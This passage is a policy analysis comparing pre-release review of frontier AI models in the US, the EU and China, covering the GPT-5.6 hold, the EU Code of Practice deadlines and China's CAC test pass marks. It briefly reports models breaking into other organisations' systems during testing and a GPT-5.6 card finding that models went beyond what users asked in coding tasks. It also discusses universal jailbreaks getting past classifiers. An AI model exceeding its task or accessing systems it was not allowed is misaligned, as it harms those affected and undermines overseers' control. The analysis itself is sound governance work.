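OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June. Without the hold, attackers would have had access to it during the last two weeks of human testing. Preventing this was one benefit of the hold that doesn't depend on Altman's word.

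The hold may also have hurt defenders outside the approved group more than it hindered attackers, because OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. The Next Web noted that the delay also gave rivals time to court OpenAI's customers, though Anthropic's Fable 5 was itself unavailable until 1 July.

### Did OpenAI need permission?

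The White House denied having approved anything. "No such permission is required or granted", an official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the order's clause on licensing.

Other accounts are hard to reconcile with this. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that Lutnick had called Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval from government agencies, even though OpenAI had already agreed to the delay. According to Smillie, OpenAI said it had received approval from the government's leadership.

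The account of the warning comes from unnamed sources, and the one who spoke to Axios described Lutnick's conversation with Altman more mildly. But in both versions, Lutnick expected the government to approve the model before its release. OpenAI also acted as if it needed that approval, announcing a launch date only after the government had agreed.

OpenAI had good reason to comply, because Commerce had imposed export controls on Anthropic only two weeks earlier. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, describes those controls as an implicit threat to every future frontier model. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached much the same view. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order in effect set up involuntary licensing, and that the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 proved it.

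The White House has a point about the order, because OpenAI could have released GPT-5.6 under it on 26 June without breaking any rule. In practice, Lutnick had the power to approve the release because he could impose export controls if OpenAI refused, and OpenAI had just seen him use them. The process therefore worked as a review with revision, with a staged release in the meantime but no published standard for passing.

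This kind of approval power is less dependable than one granted by Congress. An official can use it against one company and spare the next. A company might also refuse and go to court. It would have a fair chance of winning, given the doubts about whether export rules cover hosted models, but it could lose months of sales first.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, quoted in Tom's Hardware, predicted that arbitrary and unexplained use of export controls would make companies delay their new models. The extra time may do little for safety, because a company that fears an unexplained order has no guidance on which flaws to fix. People who think development is too fast might still welcome the delay.

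### The framework finished in August

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August officials showed invited companies the final version, which they could not scan or photograph. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, reported that even those companies were essentially relying on memory. The White House had still not released the text by 13 October, when Adam Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, discussed what remained unknown about it in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

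The public therefore knows the framework's contents mainly through unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on the day of the August meeting, a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who used it. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, with no single office in charge.

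Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they planned to release. This makes it less likely that a later checkpoint will make the results out of date, as happened with Claude Mythos Preview. Thirty days would also be much longer than the week or so that the government institutes often had with Anthropic's models. But a developer that submits a nearly finished model has less time to fix it before launch, and may be more reluctant to try.

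"Closed" here means that the developer keeps the weights. The framework excludes open models and does not restrict them after release. According to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, administration officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering extending it to open-weight models.

The exemption makes some sense for models from China. Developers take part in the framework to stay in the government's "good graces", according to a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and Chinese developers don't care about that. Officials have other tools for Chinese models, such as restrictions on the American companies that host them.

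The exemption makes much less sense for American developers of open models. They could submit a model before release as easily as OpenAI can, and the case for checking it first is stronger, because nobody can recall the weights afterwards. A developer could even avoid the review by publishing its model's weights, though few companies would give away their most valuable model to save 30 days. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of an oligopoly of closed models than of competition from Chinese models. The exemption may therefore have been meant to favour open models.

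A second gap concerns what models do before release. Axios reported that the framework has no process for companies to report publicly on real incidents caused by unreleased models, such as the Hugging Face break-in. The order's benchmark would not fill this gap, since it measures how well a model can hack, not how likely it is to do so unasked. For example, OpenAI's preview card for GPT-5.6 said that the new models were more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what a user had asked for in coding tasks, although they rarely did so.

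### GPT-6 Astra and later models

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model rated Critical for cyber capability, on 3 September, a month after the agencies finished the framework. The day before, Altman called the federal review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He was speaking at a public event in an interview with Lutnick, where criticism would have been awkward. He had predicted after GPT-5.6 that the next review would go more smoothly, and his comment suggests that it did, but it doesn't show how long officials had the model, what they found, or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

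Participation is voluntary, so outsiders can't assume that every frontier model goes through the process. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, for example, is a closed frontier model of the kind the framework seems to cover, but that alone doesn't show that Google submitted it or that officials objected to it.

### What secrecy protects

There are good security reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A serious test of hacking ability contains attack tasks, perhaps including unpatched flaws, and publishing them would help attackers. It would also spoil the test, because developers could train their models on the tasks, deliberately or by accident, and a high score would then be weak evidence of ability against new targets. If the precise threshold were public, a developer could tune its model to score just below it. Foreign governments might also learn from the threshold which capabilities American agencies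 find hard to defend against.

The argument for secrecy doesn't cover the whole framework, because knowing a deadline or a route of appeal wouldn't help an attacker. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, and the White House has not claimed that publishing the framework would be dangerous. An official told Axios only that the White House would not necessarily share unclassified material with everyone. Semafor asked the White House for its reasons and got no answer. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the decision was "baffling".

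De Mooy, an AI governance consultant, accepts that pre-release security review is reasonable and that some of its technical detail should stay secret. She bases her proposal on export controls, for which the American government has for decades published thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, so that companies could work out their obligations while its assessment methods stayed classified. She suggests a public measure of computing power or capability that developers could use to tell whether to expect a review, with the detailed tests kept secret.

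She lists five questions that a developer, a customer or a member of Congress should be able to answer. The table compares her proposals with what was public by October 2026.

| Question | What De Mooy proposes | What was public |
|---|---|---|
| Which models are covered? | Unclassified categories of capability and a stated standard of evidence | Reports of a definition with its main terms unclear |
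| How long can a review last? | A maximum period, with release by default when it ends | "Up to 30 days", with no rule on extensions or on what happens afterwards |
| Who gets early access? | Published criteria | "Trusted partners", with no criteria |
| How can a developer object? | Written reasons and an appeal to another government authority | No published procedure |
| What does the public learn? | Yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes, and prompt notice of any restriction | No commitment to publish either |

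Release by default is the most contentious of these proposals. It would protect developers from a slow reviewer, but a reviewer who ran out of time might let a dangerous model through. De Mooy answers that officials could still restrict the model after the deadline if they cited a legal power and gave their reasons. That seems a fair division of the risk if such a power exists. For a hosted model it may not, in which case Congress would have to create one. The Center for American Progress also thinks the president may need a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

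Favouritism in the federal review would be hard to detect because there are no published rules against which to check a decision. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model and refuses the other's, or that clears a company in which the president's family has invested while holding back a competitor. It offers no evidence that either has happened.

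The complaint that the review favours large firms has more evidence behind it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, while the three leading companies had commented on the draft. A company that knows what reviewers look for can prepare its evidence and schedule its launch around the review. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider whether their timetables should allow for the 30 days. That is hard to do without knowing whether a model will be covered.

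The disadvantage is smaller than it sounds for most of the firms left out, because their models are probably too weak for the framework to cover. Open models are also exempt, which spares their developers a possible delay that OpenAI and Google may face. The secrecy most hurts a smaller company that is about to reach the frontier with a closed model, because it would be meeting the rules for the first time while its larger rivals were using them for the second or third. Semafor reported that such a company may also decide not to volunteer, because it doesn't know what it would be agreeing to. The government would then lose its early look at a model from a developer it knows less well than the big three.

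## The European Union: a report to the regulator without prior approval

The European Union has much of what critics of the American federal review asked for, including published rules and named legal powers. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce their risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these duties through its AI Office. But the developer decides whether to release a model, and the AI Office might not receive the full safety report until three weeks after launch.

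### Which models and which rules

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and could have a significant impact across the EU. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets a legal threshold, such as one for computing power, or after learning that it will. The AI Office may therefore know about a model well before its release. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, the Commission can also designate a model as having systemic risk if it discovers the model itself.

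The law's main list of duties is in *Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Developers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model and its hardware from intruders, and evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) turns these duties into ten detailed commitments on safety and security.

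Signing the Code is voluntary, but most relevant developers have done so, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the law. Following the Code helps demonstrate compliance but doesn't conclusively prove it.

### The developer's own decision

A signatory first writes a safety framework. For each main risk, the framework sets measurable tiers, defined mostly by what a model can do, and describes the safeguards each tier requires. At least one tier must lie above the model's current level. Every signatory must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The framework must also explain whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision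 to proceed.

Before putting a model on the EU market, the developer identifies and analyses its risks and decides whether they are acceptable. The developer must leave a safety margin, because tests can understate a model's abilities and safeguards can fail. If the risks are unacceptable, the developer must hold back or restrict the model, improve its safeguards and assess it again.

Under the Code, a signatory may release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. But the developer sets the standard for acceptable risk and judges whether the model meets it.

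### What the AI Office receives, and when

The developer explains its decision in a Model Report, which must justify why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. The report also contains all the test results relevant to the risks, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and a description of the safeguards and their limits. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them, while the public gets a summary at most.

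| What the developer must do | Latest date under the Act or the Code |
|---|---|
| Notify the Commission of the model | Two weeks after it meets the threshold, or after the developer knows it will |
| Confirm the safety framework | Four weeks after that notice, and two weeks before the model enters the market |
| Give the AI Office the framework | Five business days after confirming it |
| Give the AI Office the Model Report | When the model enters the market, or up to 15 business days later if the developer sends an interim report |
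| Update the report because of a deliberate change to the model | Before the changed model enters the market |
| Update the report because of an incident or new evidence | Within "a reasonable amount of time" |
| Give the AI Office an updated report | Five business days after confirming it |

Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip an update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable one will replace it on the market within a month, or if it qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model for every risk.

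A developer can use the 15-day extension only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, and must send an interim report without delay. The interim report has to include the developer's reasons for proceeding, but not the test results or the reports of outside evaluators. During the extension, the AI Office could therefore have the argument for releasing a model but not most of the evidence.

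Neither Article 55 nor the Code requires the AI Office to approve the report, or even reply to it, before release. China, by contrast, requires approval before a public launch. The European deadline depends on when the model enters the EU market, so a developer that releases a model in the United States first has to submit only the earlier notice and framework until it launches in the EU.

### When the developer may leave out external evaluation

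Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in November that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to have outside experts test them, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Article 55 requires testing but doesn't mention outside experts. The Code explicitly requires them, so a developer that hasn't signed it might argue that thorough internal testing is an adequate alternative.

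Signatories must have qualified, independent evaluators test the model for each systemic risk unless one of two conditions applies:

1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model with regard to that risk.
2. The developer has failed to appoint qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying those it identified. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

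To meet the first condition, the developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible error or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. The developer must also know of no other difference, such as a change in the safeguards, that could materially raise the risk. A new flagship model will rarely pass the benchmark test, but a smaller and cheaper version of an existing model often could.

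The reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025. Otherwise, it must have gone through the full assessment, its developer must have found the risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received the report. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think it unsafe. But the AI Office need not have agreed with the report, so one mistaken judgement by the developer could exempt several later models from outside testing. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

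When external evaluation takes place, the Code gives evaluators better terms than they have usually had. It treats 20 business days as adequate for most risks and methods, much longer than the British and American institutes often had. Evaluators should also have suitable access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. The developer attaches the evaluators' reports to its own, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. It explains whether their findings influenced its decision, but doesn't have to follow their advice.

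Outside testing should continue after release. Unless the model is similarly safe or safer, the developer must give enough independent evaluators free access to it, again including the version with the fewest safeguards. The developer can't delay the evaluators' publications by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk. Anthropic's agreements with METR, by comparison, allowed the company to veto publication.

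### What follows an inadequate report

The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff question the developer and suggest improvements. It has also had formal powers since 2 August 2026.

The European Commission can demand documents and information from the developer under *Article 91* of the AI Act. If the answers are insufficient to judge compliance, *Article 92* allows it to test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. Before any test, it must consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The developer then has to provide access through an API (the interface that software uses to reach the model) or by other means, which may include the source code.

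The European Commission's *Article 93* allows three kinds of measure:

- Steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain general duties such as documentation.
- New safeguards, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk.
- Restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Under the law, the Commission can request new safeguards only after an evaluation, but this condition doesn't apply to requests to withdraw a model. Read literally, the law could let the Commission request withdrawal, the harsher measure, without having tested the model, though a court would probably expect good evidence. The developer can also offer its own fixes, and the Commission may then make them binding and close the case. This makes the procedure a review with revision for a model already on the market.

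The law calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer for breaking the Act's rules, giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. It must show that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, share its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Anthropic had no comparable procedure available to it when the Commerce Department stopped Claude Fable 5 within a day of Amazon's warning.

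### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set concerned safety, security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or taken part in the AI Office's informal dialogues.

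The EU AI Office questioned companies about safety, including OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising a Euronews report, says the office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient.

All the companies replied, and on 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. It asked how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them, which had affected Europe, and how the companies had changed their practices. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some from the press. She added that developers themselves sometimes didn't know what their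 agents were doing. If so, even an honest report could omit the most important facts.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they enter the market, but Article 55 requires developers to address risks that may stem from a model's development. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that view, the AI Office would struggle to force a developer to hand over an unreleased model that had stayed inside its test environment, even if the office knew the model was coming.

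*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), dated 24 November, still described only information requests. No formal evaluation, binding measure or fine appears to have become public by early December. In September, the Commission was also building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### One weakness before launch, another a month after

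Suppose the developer of Kestrel, the hypothetical model used earlier, has signed the Code and plans to launch it in Europe on Monday 1 March. On 22 February its staff find a universal jailbreak that gets Kestrel to help with serious cyberattacks. Under the developer's own framework, the risk is no longer acceptable.

The Code now forbids the launch until the developer has dealt with the problem. The developer retrains the classifier, tries the jailbreak again, and looks for new ones. The external evaluators tested the old classifier, so their results are weak evidence of how well the new one works. Giving them another 20 business days would move the launch to about 22 March. Retesting one safeguard might take less time, but the developer could also decide that its own tests are enough and launch on 1 March as planned.

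The AI Office has no part in that choice. The Code does not require the developer to report the jailbreak immediately if nobody has used it to cause harm. The full report should include the relevant test results and the limits of the repair. It is due on 1 March, but with an extension it could arrive as late as 22 March, when customers will have been using Kestrel for three weeks.

On 1 April an outside researcher finds a second jailbreak, which gets past the new classifier. The developer must reconsider whether the risk is acceptable and restrict or withdraw Kestrel if necessary. It must also update its report, but only within a "reasonable" time. If an attacker has already used Kestrel in a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer must send an initial incident report within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption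 of critical infrastructure.

If the updated report is weak, the AI Office can ask questions, test Kestrel and request new safeguards or a withdrawal. It would need to move much faster than it did in 2026, when about ten weeks passed between its first and second sets of questions. During a similar delay, users would depend mainly on the developer to fix the fault.

### Can a report be revisable and still arrive in time?

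The case for a revisable report is that models keep changing after release, so a single assessment soon goes out of date. The Code therefore calls for regular updates and a list of the conditions that would overturn the original justification. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice and could meaningfully improve safety if developers widely adopt it.

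The Future Society and other groups, in an open letter summarised by Uuk, point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. Better verification would help, but if it starts when the report arrives, it will usually come too late to prevent a dangerous release.

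The threat of a fine or withdrawal can make a developer more careful before launch, and the AI Office can raise concerns informally once it knows a model is coming. These protections are useful when the developer can patch the model on its own servers, but much weaker when the developer is about to publish the weights or when the first successful attack could do enormous damage.

The EU could require the full report, with its test results and external evaluations, 20 business days before market entry and still let developers update it afterward, as they do now. The AI Office could then question a weak argument while the developer still had time to fix the model. An earlier deadline wouldn't by itself let the AI Office stop a release, and the dispute over whether the Act covers unreleased models suggests that lawmakers would have to grant that power explicitly.

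## China: security assessment and registration before public launch

A company needs government approval before it can offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also supervises online content, reviews the company's documents, tests the service and enters it in a public register. If the service does not pass, the company can change it and apply again. The national test standard mainly covers forbidden political content, discrimination and other harmful answers, whereas British and American government testers concentrate on weapons and hacking.

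### Which services need approval

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, explains that they apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. After public comments on the draft, the drafters excluded research, development and internal company use that do not provide a service to the public.

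Services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people must also undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms. In practice, this covers ordinary chatbots and image generators. Covington's *A Practitioner's Guide to China's New Generative AI Reg* (2023) notes that the Measures do not define "to the public" and expects officials to interpret it case by case. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, by the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise, draws on 2024 interviews with Chinese lawyers. It reports that, according to some industry insiders, officials read the term broadly and sometimes include products meant only for businesses.

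Companies may meet three procedures, which English reports often run together.

| Procedure | What it covers | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Recommendation, deep-synthesis and generative algorithms with public influence | Describe the algorithm and submit a self-assessment |
| Registration of a generative AI service | A public service whose model the company developed, fine-tuned or runs itself | Submit a security assessment and let officials test the service before launch |
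| Local registration | A public service that directly calls a registered model, for example through an API | Submit a shorter file without a security assessment report |

Algorithm filing is the oldest of these. It began in 2022 with rules for recommendation algorithms, which require a company to file within ten working days of starting its service. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026) describes how the 2023 rules on deep synthesis, which includes AI-generated text and images, extended the duty to companies that supply the technology to others. Bit Wise's lawyers regarded this filing as largely a formality. Registration of a generative AI service developed alongside it and is much harder.

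Whether a company needs full or local registration depends on how it uses the model. AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*, from a firm that sells help with these procedures, says fine-tuned and independently deployed models need full registration. Using another company's technology doesn't always remove that requirement. Mercedes-Benz's in-car assistant relies on Douyin's Skylark model but still went through national review, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025).

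### From the company's own tests to a registration number

The southern city of Guangzhou has published a guide for applicants, Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. It sets out the following steps for full registration:

1. The company contacts the provincial cyberspace office and obtains the registration form.
2. It assesses its service internally and writes a security assessment report.
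3. It submits the report with its service agreement, privacy policy, data-labelling rules, blocked keywords and test questions. It also gives officials test accounts, some with its moderation rules applied and some without.
4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service.
5. If the service passes, the office sends the file to the CAC for a second document review and technical review. If it passes again, the company receives a registration number and the CAC publishes it.

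The unmoderated accounts let officials see what the model produces without an outside filter, much like the reduced-safeguard versions that British and American testers receive.

The company can do the assessment itself. The national standard also serves as a reference for third-party evaluation institutions, so a company could hire one to apply the same tests. Some of the lawyers cited by Bit Wise said that the CAC outsources its own testing too, but they didn't identify the testers. Bit Wise's sources disagreed about whether every provincial office tests models or some just forward the documents.

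Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a licence. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reported that, according to lawyers, many firms only had to register their assessments with local offices. It also quotes Matt Sheehan, who found that regulators withheld acceptance until a model satisfied them. The Guangzhou procedure supports Sheehan, since officials give the company a number only after testing the service. The CAC therefore has approval power over the public launch, whatever the law calls it.

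App stores help enforce the rules. On 31 July 2023 a leading store announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services because they lacked the required permits, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023). The CAC also acts against products already in use. By July 2026 the first phase of one campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. The bulletin's summary doesn't give the number that were unregistered.

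### The pass marks

The current national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Baidu, Alibaba, Huawei and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted it, so some companies helped write the standard used to review them.

The standard lists 31 types of risk. The company prepares one bank of questions to check whether the model's answers contain any of them, a second of questions the model should refuse, and a third of questions it should answer. Assessors then draw random samples from each bank.

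| What the test measures | Minimum size of bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for human checks and 1,000 for technical checks | At least 90% acceptable in each |
| Refusal of questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Refusal of questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

An answer is acceptable if it contains none of the 31 risks. The 90% threshold applies to the model's output before any other processing, so keyword filtering can't help a model meet it. This threshold is in the main requirements, while both refusal thresholds are in an appendix of reference methods. Under those methods, a model's output is "non-compliant" if it misses any of these thresholds.

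The limit on refusals prevents a developer from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. The bank of questions that the model should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and heroic martyrs, among other subjects.

The training data has separate pass marks. Human assessors check at least 4,000 items of each kind, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Technical checks cover at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be acceptable.

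Suppose the developer of Kestrel, the hypothetical model used earlier, wants to launch it in China and uses the smallest permitted samples.

| Test | Kestrel's result | Mark | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers, human check | 943 of 1,000 | At least 900 | Pass |
| Acceptable answers, technical check | 951 of 1,000 | At least 900 | Pass |
| Questions it should refuse | 291 of 300 refused | At least 285 | Pass |
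| Questions it should answer | 21 of 300 refused | At most 15 | Fail |

Kestrel is non-compliant because it refused six more harmless questions than allowed. Its developer can train it to answer more questions about, say, Chinese history, but must then repeat the other tests, because a model that refuses less often may also answer questions it should refuse.

With samples this small, a model can pass or fail by chance. If Kestrel refused 7% of all suitable harmless questions, it would still pass a random test of 300 about one time in ten. If its true rate were 4%, it would fail about 15% of the time. A larger sample would reduce both errors, and the standard sets no maximum sample size.

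### What happens after a failure

If a service fails at the provincial office, the Guangzhou Municipal Industry and Information Technology Bureau tells the company to correct its documents or adjust the model in line with the office's comments, then submit again. If it fails at the CAC, the company must start the registration again. The provincial stage therefore allows revision, while the national stage is formally closer to an approve-or-reject review, though the company can always apply again.

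Lawyers described the process as a loop. One told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because if it doesn't pass, it adjusts its model and tries again. Some companies may repeat this for a long time. A model can go through several rounds of fine-tuning before the CAC is satisfied.

Officials publish only successful registrations, so nobody outside the government can say how often companies resubmit. In May 2024 the news outlet 36Kr counted 305 Chinese models, of which about 45% were registered. The rest had not necessarily failed, since research institutions had built 60 of the 305 models and may never have planned a public service.

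Some revision happens before companies formally apply, so a count of resubmissions would miss it. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, companies first consult the provincial office informally, and reviewers point out likely problems. The site also puts the first provincial review at ten working days. Its account is weaker evidence than an official guide, but Beijing openly offers applicants similar one-on-one guidance. The city says introducing this guidance cut the average filing time from four months to two, as reported in GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

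The best official figure available for registration time is an average of two months, but it covers only Beijing, and it is unclear from the announcement whether it includes time spent on repairs. If the average counts only completed registrations, it also leaves out companies still going through review and repairs. For comparison, an older security assessment for online services generally took less than a month, according to Mondaq.

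The number of registered services has grown quickly. The table combines figures from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

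| Date | Fully registered services | Locally registered applications | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 | Digital Policy Alert |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 | MLex |
| End of February 2026 | 796 | 481 | Digital Policy Alert |
| End of August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 | ABC Color |
| End of October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 | ABC Color |

The CAC registered about 37 services a month in 2025 and about 66 a month in September and October 2026. Faster handling and a larger number of applicants may each explain part of the increase. Because these figures count services, they don't show how many different models or companies have passed.

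### Political content and dangerous capabilities

The first group of risks in the standard is content that violates "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert the state, harm to the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information. The second group is discrimination. Together, the two groups contain 17 risks. The main question bank must have at least 50 questions for each of these and at least 20 for each of the other risks. The bank of questions the model should refuse has to cover only these 17.

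The remaining 14 risks concern commercial wrongs (such as copyright infringement), harm to people's rights and health, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information. Western developers also test for many of these problems. Political censorship is a large part of the Chinese review, but the standard also covers ordinary consumer protection.

None of the 31 types specifically mentions biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. Questions about them could fall under national security, terrorism or harm to health. But testing whether a model's answers are acceptable doesn't measure whether the model could help an expert design a weapon or could break into a network on its own.

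The standard addresses some technical security by requiring companies to check their models for backdoors and monitor inputs for attacks. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), an earlier document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, also called for a security assessment of the supply chain for a model's hardware and software. But the standard's output tests use prepared questions, so a model could pass them all and still be vulnerable to a determined attacker. UK AISI's experts, by contrast, spent hours or months searching for new jailbreaks.

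The 90% mark would also be far too low for the most serious dangers. It allows up to 100 bad answers in 1,000, which may be tolerable if most are crude or biased remarks that a filter can catch, but not if even one gives working instructions for a biological weapon.

The CAC may test for such dangers without publishing its methods. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected the tests to focus mainly on content control, but none of them had an official account of the tests.

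### How companies adapt

The standard suggests that companies build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test again. Its rules for question banks do not require companies to keep these questions separate from those in the formal assessment, so a company could train a model on questions later used to assess it.

Some of this training is useful. A model trained not to insult an ethnic group in a thousand test answers may also behave better with real users. Monthly updates to the question banks make memorised answers less useful, but the company writes the updates. The officials' own testing through the accounts is a stronger protection, provided they ask questions the company hasn't seen. CSET, which translated the Standardization Administration of China standard, thought it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures were, given fierce competition and how quickly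 Chinese companies change their models.

Even after registration, the standard calls for another assessment when there is an important update, but the company may do this one in-house. Bit Wise found signs that the CAC stays in contact with providers after launch, much as it does with other online platforms.

There is better evidence of delayed launches. Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime were among the first eight organisations to receive approval, and they opened their models to the Chinese public in late August 2023, Asian Legal Business reported. Apple completed registration of Apple Intelligence, its AI system, on 8 July 2026, but the system's expected launch on mainland iPhones had still not happened by mid-October, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026). Apple's registration number contains the digits 20250616. If these are the application date, the review lasted almost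 13 months. The wait after July must have had other causes, possibly including new network permits for the phones.

A company can keep earning money during the review by selling to businesses or launching abroad first. Bit Wise suggested both as possible responses but did not measure how many companies chose them.

Publishing a model's weights may be another way to release it without waiting for the review. The Measures regulate services that generate content for the Chinese public, and 段 and colleagues read them as excluding development that provides no such service. Posting weights for download therefore seems to fall outside the review, although Covington thought developers of the underlying models could sometimes count as service providers. Anyone who uses the weights to run a public chatbot in China needs to register it, but users abroad can download them before any Chinese official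 has tested the model.

Open weights attract users and outside programmers, and a developer that wants its own public chatbot in China still has to register it. Avoiding registration therefore may not be the main reason Chinese developers publish weights.

The CAC does review models that run on a user's phone as part of a service. It registered seven such services in July 2026 and three more, from Honor, Xiaomi and StepFun, in September, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】網信辦：新增3款手機端生成式AI服務備案* (2026). Under the national standard, the user must activate the service through an official channel, and the provider must check its output on the phone and send security updates. A developer that only publishes weights has no comparable control.

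## American laws and bills on audits and the power to block

American states have chosen weaker measures than China, where regulators approve a chatbot before the public can use it. In 2026 Illinois and California passed laws on outside audits of AI developers, but both laws leave the decision to release a model with the developer. Members of Congress have proposed giving federal officials the power to stop a model, and Anthropic has asked for courts to have that power.

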